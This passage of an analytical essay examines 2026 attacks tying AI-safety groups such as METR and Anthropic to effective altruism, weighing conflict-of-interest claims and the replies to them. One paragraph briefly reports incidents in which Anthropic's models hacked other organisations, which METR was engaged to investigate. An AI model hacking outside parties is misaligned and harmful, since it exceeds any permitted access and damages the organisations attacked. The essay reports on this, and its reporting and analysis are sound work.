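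The next step in Bass's argument, from Good Ventures to METR, is less secure. According to Habryka, the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money. METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026, and the strength of Bass's argument depends on who made them and how much of their wealth is in Anthropic. His claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is wrong in any ordinary sense, because METR refuses payment from AI companies, though it accepts extensive free use of their models for testing.

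Coxon is also a poor example for Bass. He accused Anthropic by name of gambling with people's lives and asked for a slowdown, which seems unlikely to protect the value of its shares.

A narrower version of the argument still holds. An honest evaluator can still hesitate to harm people she knows, or a company whose success helps to fund her field. Readers of her report are entitled to know about both ties. The same standard applies to Sacks, on the other side of the dispute. His investment firm holds stakes in many AI start-ups, and some administration officials privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking regulation, according to the Hindustan Times.

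METR was already working inside Anthropic by then. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic had announced an eight-week arrangement for METR to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked other organisations. The critics had given readers a reason to distrust any mild verdict from METR.

### The replies

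METR's most useful answer was the disclosure that Gyges had quoted. It gave critics their best material, but it also led Gyges to praise METR's "professionalism and candor" in an otherwise damning article.

Moskovitz replied that his family's Anthropic shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". This addresses the suspicion that he was spreading fear to make himself richer, but not the dependence Bass had described, because a foundation can make larger grants when its shares are worth more. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving pointed out that the shares had not gone to his organisation, but this will reassure few people who know how closely it works with the foundation.

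Anthropic continued to distance itself from EA, and Amodei still denied being a member. RAND had responded similarly in 2025, when its spokesperson rejected Fox's description of Matheny and said that existential threat was "not the lens" through which RAND approached AI.

CEA did the opposite, in keeping with its 2025 strategy. Zachary Robinson told AFP in November that the scrutiny was a chance to open up because "people are curious to learn about us now". He conceded that some of EA's ideas were strange enough that people could misunderstand them in good faith. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good that the movement had no leader, even if that meant "sometimes the story doesn't get told". Robinson pointed to attendance at the EA Global conference in New York in mid-October as a sign that EA was recovering, but the people who attended are a poor guide to those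 who had been frightened off.

### From October to December

In October three researchers said OpenAI had fired them, and wrote that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work there. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a senior post on the company's safety team, called Trump's accord "no substitute for hard law". On 31 October Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight existed.

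The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will be able to issue subpoenas from 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is a running list of the technology inquiries that lawmakers say they want. Its entries for the last week of November and 1 December concern Google's conduct towards schools, Nvidia's chips in China and the companies that supply technology to the Department of Homeland Security. They do not include the investigation of Anthropic and its allies that Bass had demanded. Democrats who distrust AI companies could still take it up, since a conflict of interest at METR would concern anyone who wants independent oversight.

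The attacks do not seem to have calmed the public, though their effect is unknown. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and suggests that hostility to AI had grown since the administration began its campaign. A single poll cannot show a rise, and if there was one, the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and several chief executives' calls to slow down are more obvious causes than the campaign. The poll question also did not measure opinion of effective altruism, since a voter could fear AI while disliking the movement or never having heard of it.

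### What a neutral name could not hide

The Stanford Review linked four organisations to effective altruism, METR, Redwood Research, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, although none of them has the term in its name. Much of the evidence was about individual people and was older than the organisations, such as the forum account that Barnes opened eight years before METR existed. The links were easier to trace because effective altruists had published a great deal about their own grants, conferences and disagreements.

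Neutral names may still have been useful. If Guidelight had called itself an effective altruist group, its critics would have had less to reveal, but some of the 1,300 signatories might have refused to sign. Bannon might have stayed away from Humans First if it had advertised effective altruists' role in its origins, or he might have signed anyway because he cared about the demand. The autumn's events do not allow a comparison between similar organisations with and without the EA name.

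The choice of targets suggests that the EA label was not the main reason for the attacks. Amodei denied belonging to EA, yet he got far more abuse from officials than Robinson, who runs the organisation at its centre. Amodei ran one of the most valuable AI companies, had quarrelled with the Pentagon and had just called for a slowdown.

The maps cannot show how often distancing succeeds, because they include only people whose ties somebody found. A researcher who left the movement in 2023 and whose past interested nobody would not appear on them.
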